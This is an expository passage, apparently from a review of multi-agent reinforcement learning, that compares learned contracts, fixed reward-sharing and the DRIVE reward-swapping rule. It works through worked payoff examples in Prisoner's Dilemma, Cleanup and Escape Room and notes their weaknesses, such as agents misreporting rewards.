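Learning agents can find good contracts, at least when the designers give them a suitable set to choose from. Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one of these, Cleanup, an agent could propose a price of up to 0.2 that the other agents would pay for each piece of waste removed. Standard learning methods did well in the simple games but struggled in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because an agent can't judge a contract until everyone has learned how to behave under it.

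To solve this, they trained the agents in two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn what each contract is worth to them. For the last tenth, they keep their way of playing fixed and learn only which contracts to propose and accept. This gives a recipient some protection against accepting a contract that only looks good. In most of the more complex games, the agents matched or exceeded the total reward of a centralised system trained on the joint reward. Agents that could only give one another gifts did much worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup.

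Christoffersen and colleagues report total rewards, so their results don't show how much anyone other than the proposer gained. They also relaxed the veto in the second stage of training to help the agents explore, so that only two randomly chosen agents, apart from the proposer, had a say in whether a contract took effect. In a group of eight, a contract could therefore take effect against the wishes of up to five of the others.

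### Agreeing to share rewards

A contract about individual actions needs a price for each of them. Willis and colleagues propose a simpler agreement, which the agents make once, before playing. Each keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent *i* ends up with

*r*ᵢ′ = *s* *r*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards),

where *n* is the number of agents. The self-interest level of a game is the largest *s* at which cooperating is still every agent's best choice, whatever the others do. A high level means that agents need to share only a little.

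In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets 0. If both players keep a fraction *s*:

- Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3, and defecting earns 4*s*.
- Against a defector, cooperating earns 4(1 − *s*), and defecting earns *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1.

Cooperating and defecting are equally good in both cases at *s* = 3/4, so the self-interest level is 3/4. If the players share slightly more than a quarter of their rewards, cooperating is better in both cases. In the paper's versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt, players have to share a third of their rewards.

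Larger groups can sometimes share less by choosing whom to share with. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. With equal sharing, each player can keep only 3/5 of its reward, but if each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, each can keep 3/4.

Cooperation needs far more sharing in games with many steps. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first trained agents to act selfishly, then lowered *s* in stages until the group's total reward was close to its maximum. With seven agents, the self-interest level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in a version of Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup, so the agents had to give away roughly 70% of what they earned. These estimates are approximate because they come from five training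 runs and a limited set of values for *s*.

A third game, in which agents ate different kinds of mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Mushrooms that reward everyone cause more of the same kind to grow, so even a selfish agent does best to eat them. The agents learned this only when the researchers added players gradually during training.

In Cleanup, before agents shared rewards, three of them cleaned at the start of an episode and left as soon as apples appeared. With sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time and got its reward from its share of the others' apples. If the other six collect the average total of about 4,600 apples and everyone keeps a quarter of its own reward, the cleaner receives about 577 and each harvester ends up with about 673. This split is much more equal than the one under LIO, where the harvester overpaid, and a harvester that pays a fixed share of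 its apples can't pay out more than it collects.

If the agreement is binding, a fixed share also prevents a giver from cutting its payments once the recipient has learned to cooperate. But the smallest share that produces cooperation may not be fair. In the modified Escape Room with fixed roles, the two agents would share both the door agent's reward of 1.1 and the lever agent's penalty of 1. If each keeps 11/21 (about 52%) of its own reward or penalty, the lever agent breaks even and its partner gets the whole surplus of 0.1. They get 0.05 each only if both keep half.

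Sharing also requires accurate information about what each agent has earned. An agent that can hide part of its reward hands over less, and the others cannot detect this from the payments alone. Willis and colleagues also assume that all agents value a unit of reward equally, which may not be true of agents with different designers.

### Swapping the gains and losses

DRIVE, the scheme that Altmann and colleagues compare with LIO, has no offers to accept or contracts to sign. Instead, agents continually compare their rewards and adjust them according to a fixed rule:

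1. After each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours as a request.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The agent that sent the request adds the lowest difference it receives to its own reward.
4. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own reward.

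Suppose one player keeps defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and gets 0, while its partner keeps cooperating and gets −3. The defector sends its reward, 0, and the partner replies with the difference between their rewards, −3 − 0 = −3. This swaps their payoffs, so the defector ends up with −3 and the partner with 0. If both cooperate, the difference is zero and each keeps its −1. With this exchange, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

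The rule works on any scale because the adjustment grows with the rewards. Altmann and colleagues tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and Harvest, with 20 runs per method, by making the size of the rewards rise steadily, fade, jump or oscillate during training. Under the first three patterns, DRIVE agents cooperated about as much as with constant rewards. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, then recovered. LIO agents coped well with the changes in Coins with four agents but cooperated much less in the other games.

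DRIVE removes the danger of withdrawn payment as long as every agent follows the rule, because the giver has no payment to set. But it depends on honest reports. Suppose two agents both cooperate and get −1, but one falsely reports an average of −5. The dishonest agent replies with −5 − (−1) = −4, which lowers the honest agent's reward to −5. If the dishonest agent also uses the false figure to adjust its own reward, that reward rises to 3. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. A defector can also avoid its penalty for a time by not sending requests, but it then misses any adjustments in its favour.

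Their theoretical analysis assumes that the agents are alike, and the swap can fail badly when they have different jobs. In the original Escape Room without other payments, the door agent would send its reward of 10, and the lever agent would reply with −1 − 10 = −11. The lever agent would end up with 10 and the door agent with −1, so the door agent would do worse than if it had stayed put.
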